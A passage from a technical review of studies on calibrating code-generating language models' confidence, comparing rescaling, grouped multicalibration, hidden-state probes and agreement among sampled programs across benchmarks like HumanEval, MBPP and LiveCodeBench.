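Spiess and colleagues applied Platt scaling, the two-parameter curve, to all the raw scores from their five datasets. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of the drop is bucket collapse, in which uninformative scores all move to the overall pass rate. The skill score of GPT-3.5's verbalized confidence on line completion, for example, rose from −0.92 to 0.00.

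Spiess and colleagues report an ECE after rescaling only where the skill score is at least 0.05, which is true of 18 of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. For these 18, rescaling reduced the average ECE from 0.38 to 0.05. This is slightly higher than the rescaled average for all 65, which is lowered by the uninformative scores.

The table gives the rescaled skill scores for whole functions. Before rescaling, all but one of these figures were negative.

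| | GPT-3.5, HumanEval | GPT-3.5, MBPP | Codex, HumanEval | Codex, MBPP | CodeGen2, HumanEval | CodeGen2, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average token probability | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| P(True) | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| P(True), normalized | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
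| Verbalized confidence | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Answer length only | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

On HumanEval, total probability had the worst skill score of GPT-3.5's confidence measures before rescaling, at −1.70, and the best afterward, at 0.15. Rescaling could correct the raw values, which were far too low, because programs with higher totals passed more often. Total probability also reflects code length, but length alone has no predictive skill here.

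No measure works for all three models. Average token probability works best for Codex but is useless for GPT-3.5, while P(True) is useful for GPT-3.5 but nearly useless for Codex. For CodeGen2, no measure reaches a score of 0.05. A team would have to test several measures on its own model before choosing one.

On line completion, both token measures reached skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09 for all three models, while the measures based on asking the model about its code stayed at zero. The best result on that task came from GPT-3.5 when its prompt included five similar, already-tested completions. Rescaling raised its skill score from 0.08 to 0.15, with an ECE of 0.02. On program repair, rescaling helped very little with any measure.

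### How much data, and from where

A team needs programs with known outcomes to fit the curve. Spiess and colleagues refitted it on random subsets of different sizes and found that it can take more than 64 examples to get a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and that results kept improving as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. Collecting that many is easy for a company that tests code regularly, but they would make up a large share of a benchmark like HumanEval, which has 164 problems.

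The examples used to fit the curve also have to resemble the code it will be applied to. When Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-3.5's normalized P(True) on either HumanEval or MBPP and applied it to the other, the average skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they fitted a curve to total probability on line completion and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54, far worse than if they had stated the overall pass rate every time.

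Differences in length probably explain much of this failure, since a total probability low enough to indicate serious doubt about a ten-token line is ordinary for a hundred-token function. GPT-3.5's pass rates also differ, at 33% on line completion and 65% to 72% on the two sets of functions, so even a curve that only predicted the pass rate of the task it was fitted on would be wrong when moved between lines and functions.

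### When rescaling adds almost nothing

Rathnasuriya and Yang repeated this rescaling on MBPP+ and BigCodeBench with their four smaller open models, with much less encouraging results. They rescaled average token probability, the mean probability of the least confident tenth of the tokens, and two versions of entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They tried both Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function.

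The highest skill score was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, and most were within 0.01 of zero. The most dramatic change in Brier score was for CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where Platt scaling cut it from 0.856 to 0.061. The skill score afterwards was only 0.001, so the rescaled confidence was barely more informative than giving every program a probability of about 6.5%.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Rathnasuriya and Yang did not rescale total probability or P(True), which gave GPT-3.5 its best results. Spiess and colleagues also found that average token probability had no skill on MBPP for GPT-3.5 or CodeGen2. Only Codex did better, with a skill score of 0.12.

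A rough calculation shows why the gains are so small. If the scores of passing and failing programs follow two bell curves of equal width, and half of all programs pass, even perfect rescaling gives a skill score of only about 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.6 and about 0.12 at an AUROC of 0.7. Qwen2.5-Coder's average entropy fits this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.629 on MBPP+ and a rescaled skill score of 0.036. Rescaling with a single rising curve cannot change the order of the programs, so any larger gain has to come from new information.

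### Adding facts about the problem

Campos and colleagues looked for that information in the problem and the code. They point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated on average while being overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, because the two errors cancel. Their example of an easy task is bubble sort, a standard beginner's exercise, and their hard one is fully homomorphic encryption, an advanced method of computing on encrypted data. Multicalibration is stricter than ordinary calibration because it requires stated confidence to match the pass rate within every group of programs on a chosen list, at every level of confidence.

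Campos and colleagues grouped programs by complexity, length and programming language. They measured complexity by the number of paths through the code, or by the benchmark's difficulty labels where it had them, and length by the number of characters or lines in the extracted code. A program can belong to several groups at once, such as "long", "high complexity" and "Rust".

The basic procedure starts from a set of programs with known test results and works as follows:

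1. Round every confidence to one of 20 levels.
2. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, find the gap between the pass rate and the stated confidence. Square the gap and weight it by the share of programs in that combination.
3. Pick the combination with the largest weighted error.
4. Shift the confidence of the programs in it by the size of the gap.
5. Round again and return to step 2, until every group's error is below a set limit.

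For example, suppose a model gives 600 programs a confidence of 0.9. Of the 400 short programs, 340 pass, and of the 200 long ones, 80 pass. Because the scores are identical, Platt scaling moves them all to the overall pass rate of 0.7, which gives a skill score of zero. The group procedure starts with the long programs, which have the largest error, and moves them from 0.9 to their pass rate of 0.4. It then moves the short ones to 0.85. The skill score is now 0.21, and AUROC has risen from 0.5 to 0.74 because short programs now rank above long ones, an improvement that a single rising curve can't make.

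In practice the basic procedure did poorly. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the procedure had a skill score of 0.232, below the 0.377 from Platt scaling. One likely reason is that its stopping limit of 0.05 applies to the squared gap between confidence and pass rate, so a group containing the whole dataset could meet the limit with a typical gap of 0.22.

A refined version, iterative grouped linear binning, works better than the basic procedure. It corrects wider ranges of confidence, such as every program in a group with a score at or below 0.6, so each correction draws on more examples. It also fits a Platt-style curve to each range, whereas the basic procedure only shifts the scores. It stops when the Brier score on a separate set of programs no longer improves, which guards against fitting noise.

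Campos and colleagues tested these methods on 171,420 generated answers, ten per problem from each of three open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and two multilingual benchmarks, MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval into 18 other programming languages, and McEval, which covers 40. They kept all answers to a given problem in the same part of the data, so no method was tested on a problem used to fit it.

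The table compares skill scores. The "regression" column shows scores for a simpler method, which adds one fixed correction per group to the raw confidence. The "repeated correction" column shows scores for the refined procedure. Campos and colleagues left out DeepSeek's results on LiveCodeBench because they could not reliably extract the code it generated.

| | Raw | Platt scaling | Groups, regression | Groups, repeated correction |
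|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | −0.543 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| gpt-oss-20B, LiveCodeBench | −0.075 | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-Coder, MultiPL-E | −0.350 | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.221 |
| gpt-oss-20B, MultiPL-E | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), MultiPL-E | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-Coder, McEval | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.297 | 0.317 |
| gpt-oss-20B, McEval | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
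| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), McEval | −0.670 | 0.093 | 0.447 | 0.479 |

Both group methods do better than Platt scaling in every row. Their results are usually close, and the simpler regression does better on all three MultiPL-E rows, so knowing the groups seems to matter more than which method uses them.

On McEval, the programming language is the most useful fact for correcting confidence, and complexity is the least useful. On Rust, for example, the mean squared gap between Qwen3-Coder's confidence and its pass rate is 0.556, or a typical gap of about 0.75. Platt scaling, which uses the same curve for all 40 languages, still leaves a typical gap of 0.5, while repeated correction reduces it to about 0.19. A team that works in only one language would get no benefit from language information. LiveCodeBench is all Python, so the gains there must come from length and difficulty.

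Campos and colleagues also report how often a confidence above 0.5 correctly predicts a pass and one below 0.5 a fail. In the most striking case, DeepSeek on McEval, this accuracy rises from 28.8% to more than 84% with the group methods. But Platt scaling alone reaches 73.4%, with a skill score of only 0.093. Most of the increase therefore comes from predicting a pass for fewer of the failing programs.

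### Wrong answers or missing ones

The largest gain in the study is for gpt-oss-20B on LiveCodeBench, from 0.187 to 0.764, but this comparison counts the model's missing answers as failures. In a separate experiment, Campos and colleagues report that the model failed mainly by producing no executable code. When they removed replies from which they could extract no code, 90.8% of the rest passed. They dropped the model from that experiment because they considered it uninformative there.

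A missing answer is very easy to spot. Imagine a checker that knows nothing about programming. It states a confidence of 0.908 if the reply contains code and 0 if it doesn't. If the model passes a share r of all its problems, the checker's skill score is

skill = 1 − (1 − 0.908) / (1 − r)

Campos and colleagues do not give the pass rate, r. The checker's skill is 0.82 at a pass rate of 0.5, and it falls from 0.85 to 0.69 as the pass rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The reported value of 0.764 is within that range.

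The length groups could have done the same job as this checker, because an answer with no code has a length of zero. This is an inference, since Campos and colleagues do not break down the LiveCodeBench gain by type of group. If it is right, most of the 0.764 comes from detecting empty answers, which any developer would notice without a confidence score. It would be a mistake to cite the figure as evidence that calibration can find bugs in gpt-oss's code.

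Qwen3-Coder's result holds up better. With the missing answers removed, 63.4% of its programs passed. Histogram binning, which uses no groups and replaces each level of confidence with the pass rate observed there, had a skill score of 0.278, while repeated correction with groups reached 0.416. The groups therefore help to separate working programs from broken ones. Both scores are well above any in the results for GPT-3.5 and Codex.

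It is less clear how much of that skill comes from the model's own confidence. The table shows Qwen3-Coder's results with likelihood averaged over different parts of the output, again excluding the missing answers.

| Skill score | Whole output | Code only | Last 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.257 | −0.453 | −0.474 |
| Histogram binning | 0.278 | 0.119 | 0.046 |
| Groups, repeated correction | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.358 |

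Confidence in the whole output works best, which suggests that the text around the code carries a useful signal. Confidence in the last 40 tokens has almost no skill without groups but reaches 0.358 with them, so the groups must supply nearly all of that skill. Campos and colleagues did not test the groups without any model confidence, a comparison that would show how much the confidence adds.

Some of the facts that define the groups may also be hard to obtain outside a benchmark. Length and language are simple to measure in any program, but a developer's request isn't labeled easy, medium or hard.

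### Reading internal states, line by line

A model's hidden states may also provide useful information. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that these states were more widely spread for failing programs. They suggest that future systems could use such signals to lower a model's confidence or send its code for extra checks, though they did not build a predictor from them.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, built a predictor for individual lines and tokens. A developer can use a single score for a 50-line program to judge whether it is likely to contain errors, but not to locate them.

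Gros and Devanbu needed training data that showed which parts of a failing program were wrong. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder attempt 1,775 problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and RepoCod, a set of functions from popular GitHub projects. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed. If none did, they used a reference solution where one existed. They counted any token that the repair changed as wrong, along with any line containing such a token.

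The labels are cleaner on easy problems. Model-written repairs of GPT-4o's HumanEval+ programs changed an average of 7.5 tokens, or 16% of the program. On LiveCodeBench the average was 97 tokens, or 46%, and it is hard to attribute a failure to a particular line when the repair changes nearly half the program. The study also leaves out 401 of GPT-4o's 694 LiveCodeBench failures because neither repair model could fix them, so the data underrepresent the worst failures.

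The predictor is a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. Gros and Devanbu ran each program through a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and took the hidden states from its middle layer. The probe compresses each token's state to 32 numbers, takes the maximum of each number across the tokens in a line, and converts the result into a probability that the line is correct. Because a separate small model supplies the hidden states, the method works even for GPT-4o, whose internals OpenAI doesn't release.

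The table shows skill scores for lines, averaged over five splits of the pooled data. The last row uses hidden states from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the same model that wrote the Qwen programs.

| | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, Platt scaling | Qwen2.5-Coder, raw | Qwen2.5-Coder, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Verbalized confidence for each line | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
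| Probe, 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probe, 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The probes hardly need rescaling because their training already fits them to known outcomes. Token probabilities have almost no skill for individual lines, even after rescaling. The small probe's AUROC is 0.76 for GPT-4o's lines and 0.82 for Qwen's. Both values are higher than those of any score computed from finished code that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested on whole programs, although ranking lines is a different task.

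These results depend heavily on training data from the same benchmark. When Gros and Devanbu trained the small probe on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its skill on GPT-4o's lines fell to between 0.00 (on HumanEval+) and 0.08, even with Platt scaling fitted to the new dataset. Qwen's own hidden states did better on Qwen's lines, with skill of 0.20 on HumanEval+ and 0.14 on LiveCodeBench, but only 0.01 on RepoCod.

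Part of the higher pooled score may come from the probe recognizing which benchmark a problem belongs to. GPT-4o passes 85% of the HumanEval+ problems and 24% of those from RepoCod. A probe that could only tell a short exercise from a function in a large project would therefore beat the pooled average, even if it could not detect bugs. The drop on unfamiliar datasets is consistent with this explanation, though Gros and Devanbu do not test it.

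Asking GPT-4o about each line of its code sometimes worked better than using the probe. On HumanEval+, its verbalized confidence had a raw skill score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.94, without any fitting. HumanEval+ had only 24 faulty programs, but the raw score was still 0.23 on MBPP+, which had 80. On LiveCodeBench, Platt scaling raised the score from −0.12 to 0.16, about twice the score of the small probe when it was not trained on that benchmark. On RepoCod, rescaling raised the score from −0.98 to just 0.03. Correcting verbalized confidence takes much less effort than training a probe, but verbalized confidence did worst on RepoCod, whose code most resembles real work.

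### Revising existing code

Of the tasks Spiess and colleagues tested, Platt scaling helped least with program repair. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, suspected that averaging token probabilities was the problem, because a model that revises code mostly copies existing code with high probability, and only a few tokens involve a real decision. They therefore tried using the probability of the least likely token in the output as the confidence score.

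Researchers tested 14 open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, fixing security flaws and responding to code reviewers' comments. In the test on 777 bugs, a fix counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human fix. On these bugs, the average token probability collapsed to a single value after Platt scaling for five of the models. The lowest token probability didn't collapse for any model, and it had the best Brier score for all 14.

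ECE can mislead here too, as it does for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. After rescaling, the model's average token probability has a better ECE (0.03) than its lowest token probability (0.05), but the average falls in only two of the ten confidence groups, while the minimum covers nine. Lin and colleagues do not report skill scores. Their Brier scores, together with the model's 32.9% success rate, imply a skill of about 0.05 for the average and about 0.28 for the minimum.

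The results were weaker on security flaws. On review comments, the calibration error with a single curve stayed above 0.14 for most models. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues fitted those curves on one collection of reviews and tested them on another. Similarly, the curve fitted on line completion failed on whole functions.

They then fitted a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar revisions. To form the clusters, an embedding model turns each revision's text into numbers that reflect its meaning, and an algorithm groups revisions whose numbers are close. A new revision uses the curve of its nearest cluster. If it fits none of them, it gets either the overall curve or its raw score. The method resembles multicalibration, except that the groups come from the data and don't have to be specified beforehand.

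The separate curves made little difference to bug fixing, where a single curve already worked well. They helped far more with review comments. For CodeLlama-7B, the ECE of the lowest token probability fell from 0.25 to 0.10 when any net progress towards the human revision counted as correct. Lin and colleagues chose the cluster settings using the same calibration measures they report, so their results probably overstate the method's benefit.

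None of their three measures of correctness involves running tests. The strictest is an exact match with the human revision, which counts any other working fix as wrong. The second counts an edit as correct if it brings the code closer to the human version, even if the code is still broken. The third, used only for security flaws, checks whether a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, still raises an alarm. The finding about the least likely token is promising for code generation, but it concerns small edits. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that, on whole programs, averaging over the least confident tenth of the tokens did little better than averaging over all of them.

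### Calibration inside code editors

All of these methods need a steady supply of programs with known outcomes. Spiess and colleagues suggested that a coding tool could collect them by logging its completions, along with test results or whether the developer accepted each suggestion. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues tried this with more than 24 million interactions in code editors (IDEs). They presented the results in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* at the 2026 FSE software engineering conference. The team included Spiess, Gros and Devanbu, who had worked on the earlier studies of Platt scaling and line-level confidence.

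A general Platt curve did not consistently make confidence a more useful signal of whether developers would accept a suggestion. Curves fitted to individual users could help, but only for users with enough past interactions. The general curve was limited by differences in what developers accept, which a single curve cannot reflect, and not by the amount of data.

Acceptance is also a different target from correctness. A developer may reject working code because it isn't what they wanted, or accept code with an unnoticed bug. A curve fitted to acceptance therefore predicts whether the developer will accept the code, not whether it will pass its tests. The study is weak evidence against rescaling confidence to predict test results, but strong evidence that acceptance data is a poor substitute for test results when a tool needs one curve for all users.

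Koohestani and colleagues also ran a design study, with expert designers and 153 professional developers, on how an editor should display confidence. Participants preferred colour-coded indicators to numbers. A few colours require less precision than a probability, but someone still has to choose the confidence levels at which the colour changes, and a cut-off that suits one developer, model or type of task may not suit another.

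## The view that agreement between sampled programs is the better measure

Rescaling can only use the information already in a confidence score. Sampling many programs for the same task and checking whether they behave alike can provide more. If 80 of 100 programs give the same outputs for the same inputs, the confidence in that behaviour is 0.8.

The argument for this measure is that total probability covers only one exact text, while the same behaviour can be written in many ways. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of writing a correct loop and a 30% chance of writing a correct recursive version. Each program has a total probability of 0.3, but the model's chance of producing that behaviour is 0.6. Running the programs and grouping them by output counts both versions together. It also separates programs that look nearly identical but behave differently, such as two that differ only in "<"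 and "<=".

The agreement method compares the sampled programs' outputs with each other. Like verbalized confidence, it needs no token probabilities. It also doesn't need the right answers, unlike the multi-sample method that Rakasi and colleagues tested, which ran the benchmark's own tests. Agreement relies on the assumption that a task has one right behaviour and many wrong ones, so correct programs should produce the same outputs while faulty ones differ from each other.

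### Functional clustering

Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, an MIT master's thesis, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Ask the model for n programs that solve the problem.
2. Ask a model for m test inputs, without the expected outputs.
3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox. A program's list of outputs is its signature.
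4. Put programs with identical signatures in the same cluster.
5. Take the largest cluster's share of the programs as the confidence. If it reaches a chosen threshold, return any program from that cluster. Otherwise, decline to answer.

Leaving out the expected outputs avoids one source of error, because a model that misunderstands a task would probably get those wrong too.

For LiveCodeBench, Ravuri pooled 50 programs per problem from OpenAI's GPT-4o with 50 from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. GPT-4o wrote the test inputs. A program picked at random from the pool was wrong about 65% of the time. With a threshold on the largest cluster, the error rate among returned answers fell to 2%, and the system answered 36.8% of problems. At a stricter threshold of 0.57, it answered 15.6% and made no errors.

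Ravuri chose these thresholds on the same problems, setting each one where the error rate met its target, which guarantees the 0%. That figure also covers only 33 answers out of 212 problems. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

The drop from 65% to 2% also compares different sets of problems, since the second figure leaves out those the system declined. If the system instead answers every problem with a program from the largest cluster, 51% of its answers are correct. Voting alone therefore cuts the error rate from 65% to 49%, and the rest of the drop comes from declining problems. But at the strict threshold, the system also declines 75 of the 108 problems that voting alone gets right.

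Pooling programs from two models probably helped. Each model supplied half of the programs, so a cluster with a share of 0.57 must contain programs from both. Ravuri also tested models separately, setting each one's threshold so that it answered as many problems correctly as a single attempt would on average. GPT-4o then answered 36.9% of the problems correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, so about one in ten of its returned answers was wrong. More than one in three of Claude 3 Haiku's were wrong, and the error rates of three newer GPT-4.1 models fell in between.

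The thresholds ran from 0.70 to 0.84 on HumanEval, where Ravuri used only GPT-4o's programs, and from 0.34 to 0.57 on LiveCodeBench. A share of 0.6 was therefore high enough for error-free answers on LiveCodeBench but too low for a 2% error rate on HumanEval. The share can be a good basis for accepting or rejecting programs, but it can't be read directly as the probability that a program is correct.

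### What the thesis's bound guarantees

The thesis offers "exponential guarantees" of reliability, which rest on a standard result in probability, the Chernoff bound. Let C be a cluster's true share, meaning the share it would have if the model wrote infinitely many programs. Let τ be the threshold, and suppose C is below it. The chance that the cluster's share among n sampled programs still reaches the threshold is at most

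e^(−n × D), where D = τ × ln(τ / C) + (1 − τ) × ln((1 − τ) / (1 − C))

Take a true share of 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 and 100 programs:

D = 0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.2355 − 0.1532 = 0.0823

The bound is e^(−8.23), or about 0.0003. With 50 programs it is about 0.016. The thesis's example gives roughly one in a million for 100 programs and the same gap of 0.2. But that figure requires shares closer to 0 or 1, such as a true share of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.95.

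The bound limits only the error in estimating a cluster's share, and its formula does not include correctness. If a model misreads a task in the same way 95% of the time, more samples will bring the estimate closer to 0.95 even though the program is wrong.

A second formula in the thesis gives the chance that random test inputs fail to reveal a difference between two programs. If the programs differ on a fraction δ of all inputs, the chance that m random inputs all miss the difference is (1 − δ)^m. If they differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs miss the difference 37% of the time. Inputs that a model writes are not random, and may do better or worse depending on whether they include the edge cases where the programs differ.

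### Functional entropy

Running untrusted code requires a sandbox and sometimes a database or libraries. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, avoided running the programs by having a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read pairs of them and decide whether they would always give the same outputs. For each problem, each of five models wrote one main answer with the randomness turned off and ten more with it on. A greedy procedure then sorted the 11 programs into clusters.

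Functional entropy measures how spread out the programs are. If P is a cluster's share of the programs,

entropy = −(sum over clusters of P × ln P)

confidence = 1 − entropy / ln(11)

Clusters of eight, two and one programs give a confidence of 0.68. The 11 programs would score 1 if they were all in one cluster and 0 if they all behaved differently. The score is the same for every answer to a problem, so an answer in the cluster of one would also get 0.68. A simpler score, the share of the ten extra programs that match the main answer, avoids this and ranks answers about equally well on LiveCodeBench.

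The table shows results on LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems. The skill scores are calculated from the reported Brier scores and pass rates. "Least certain token" uses the point in the program where the model's uncertainty was highest, and is the best token-based baseline for most of the models.

| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
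| Pass rate | 91% | 87% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| AUROC, functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.855 | 0.859 |
| AUROC, P(True) | 0.815 | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.752 |
| AUROC, least certain token | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.797 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| ECE, functional entropy | 0.152 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| ECE, P(True) | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.349 |
| Skill, functional entropy | −0.27 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
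| Skill, P(True) | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.39 |

For the three models with the lowest pass rates, functional entropy has a skill score of 0.34 to 0.39 without any fitting to past outcomes, while nearly all the raw skill scores that Spiess and colleagues computed for whole functions were negative. This difference is the best evidence that agreement between sampled programs can supply usable probabilities as well as a ranking.

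Gemini-2.5-Pro is the exception. It passes so often that a constant prediction of 0.91 is hard to beat, and functional entropy underestimates its chance of passing. Verbalized confidence has the best Brier score for this model, with a skill of about 0.18. The geometric mean of its token probabilities has the lowest ECE, 0.015, because it happens to be close to the pass rate, but its AUROC is only 0.58.

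The advantage over other methods is small on 386 Java problems translated from MBPP, where functional entropy has an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70 and a skill of −0.14 to 0.01. On 270 SQL query problems, AUROC ranges from 0.67 to 0.84. Bouchard and colleagues report that their three agreement scores give the best AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

They also show why methods for ordinary text don't carry over directly to code. Semantic entropy, the original version of the idea, uses a natural-language inference model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. When applied to code, that model classified nearly all the programs as equivalent. For more than 80% of the Python problems, every sampled program fell into a single cluster, and AUROC was 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models.

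The judge in functional entropy also makes mistakes, but mostly the safer kind, which is separating programs that behave the same way rather than grouping programs that don't. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the Python programs, they found that in 96% of the clusters with more than one member, all the programs behaved the same way. But the judge had separated 10% to 18% of programs from others with the same outputs, which lowers confidence in correct code. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the programs when that is practical.

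### Partial agreement in Code-MUE

Exact clustering treats two programs that differ on one input out of 20 as completely different. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures partial agreement instead. It samples 100 programs per problem and runs them on up to 20 inputs. About half of the inputs are edge cases, such as zero or an empty list, and the rest are typical inputs generated by a language model. For each pair of programs, it records the share of inputs on which both return the same value or raise the same type of error.

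These shares fill a 100-by-100 table, W. Dividing W by 100 and taking its eigenvalues λ, which reflect the sizes of the main groups of behaviour, gives the uncertainty:

uncertainty = −(sum of λ × ln λ) / ln(100)

If the programs form separate groups that never agree, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares, and the formula reduces to ordinary entropy. Two equal groups give an uncertainty of 0.15 if they disagree on every input, but only 0.04 if they disagree on a tenth of the inputs. Because programs get credit for partial agreement, the uncertainty can stay close to zero even when half of them fail on an edge case, whereas exact clustering would give a confidence of 0.5.

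Ren and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini and several open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On 200 MBPP problems, agreement between sampled programs had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, compared with 0.57 to 0.63 for the best baseline, which groups programs by similar wording. On HumanEval, agreement had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.92. Averaged token probabilities did little better than guessing on either benchmark.

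However, these AUROCs measure something different from the others in this research, because Ren and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the 100 programs passes, even if the other 99 fail. They show how well a score predicts whether the model can solve a problem at all, rather than whether a returned program works. For GPT-4.1-mini on HumanEval, the reported pass rates leave at most three unsolved problems, so there is very little evidence behind its AUROC of 0.84.

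They also report a rank correlation as strong as −0.99 between uncertainty and passing on HumanEval. Some of this correlation is automatic, because programs can't disagree much on a problem that nearly all of them pass.

### Disagreement as proof of an error

Agreement may be weak evidence that a program is right, but disagreement shows that something is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, an AAAI conference paper, built their measure on this asymmetry. Incoherence is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input. If each input has one right output, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong, and so

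incoherence ≤ 2 × error

where error is the chance that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input. If two programs disagree 40% of the time, the error is at least 20%. There is no bound in the other direction, since a model that always makes the same mistake has an incoherence of zero.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and the cleaned 426-problem version of MBPP. They sampled ten programs per problem and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' own. They ranked the models by the number of problems on which any of the programs disagreed, then by the number on which any program's output differed from the reference solution's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 means identical order.

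That makes disagreement a promising way to compare models without writing reference solutions. It is much less informative about individual problems, where the average correlation between incoherence and error was 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Disagreement revealed 69% of the MBPP problems with errors and 66% of those on HumanEval. On problems where Valentin and colleagues observed no disagreement, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% overall, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11% overall.

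### When every program makes the same mistake

The even-digits problem in HumanEval shows that sampled programs can agree and all be wrong. The task is to return the even digits between two numbers, so the answer can only include single digits. DeepSeek-Coder kept writing programs that return even integers, including 10 and 12. Ren and colleagues measured an uncertainty of 0.05 and a pass rate of zero on this problem. They suggest that "even integers in a range" is far more common in the training data than the digit version. Samples that repeat a memorized solution would also agree, whether or not the solution fits the task.

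One could reply that such errors point to unclear instructions, which someone can fix. Ravuri found four HumanEval problems on which a high-confidence cluster was wrong and added a clarification to each. One problem is to sort numbers by the sum of their digits, but the instructions don't explain how a minus sign affects the sum. With the clarifications, GPT-4o produced correct, high-confidence programs for all four. But Ravuri knew which problems had failed and what the right behaviour was, which a developer relying on the confidence score would not know.

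The thesis also attributes the few remaining errors to misread prompts, but its own results for LiveCodeBench contradict this. The system could answer 54 problems without error when the thesis excluded problems with several valid outputs and those where the model had overlooked a constraint. This rose to 78 when the thesis also excluded problems where the model had chosen a wrong algorithm. At least one program with a wrong algorithm must therefore have had higher confidence than many correct programs, and clearer prompts might not have helped.

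A more practical reply is to use several models, since different models may make different mistakes. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tested this on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench with two small open models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B. They sampled six programs per problem and looked at problems where at least three were wrong. When all six programs came from one model, at least five had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three came from each model, the figure was 6%.

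Wei and colleagues then computed entropy over clusters of 12 programs, six from each of two models, and used it to accept or reject the largest cluster's answer. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 5% of wrong answers, and counted how many right answers it accepted:

| | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 41% | 60% |

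These are large gains for the same number of programs. The correlations with correctness improved less consistently. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B strengthened the correlation from −0.674 to −0.740, but GLM4-9B alone had a correlation of −0.737. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with the smaller model from the same family made no difference. A second model seems to help most when its errors differ from the first model's, which a team can't easily check without problems whose answers it knows.

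### Ranking or calibration

Only Bouchard and colleagues measured calibration. The other four studies test how well agreement separates good programs or problems from bad ones.

| | How programs are compared | Programs per problem | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuri | Identical outputs | 100 on LiveCodeBench, 50 on HumanEval | Error rate above a threshold |
| Bouchard and colleagues | Another model's judgment | 11 | AUROC, ECE and Brier score |
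| Ren and colleagues | Share of inputs with the same result | 100 | AUROC and rank correlation |
| Wei and colleagues | Identical outputs | 12 | Correlation and share of right answers accepted |
| Valentin and colleagues | Different outputs on a random input | 10 | Correlation and share of errors detected |

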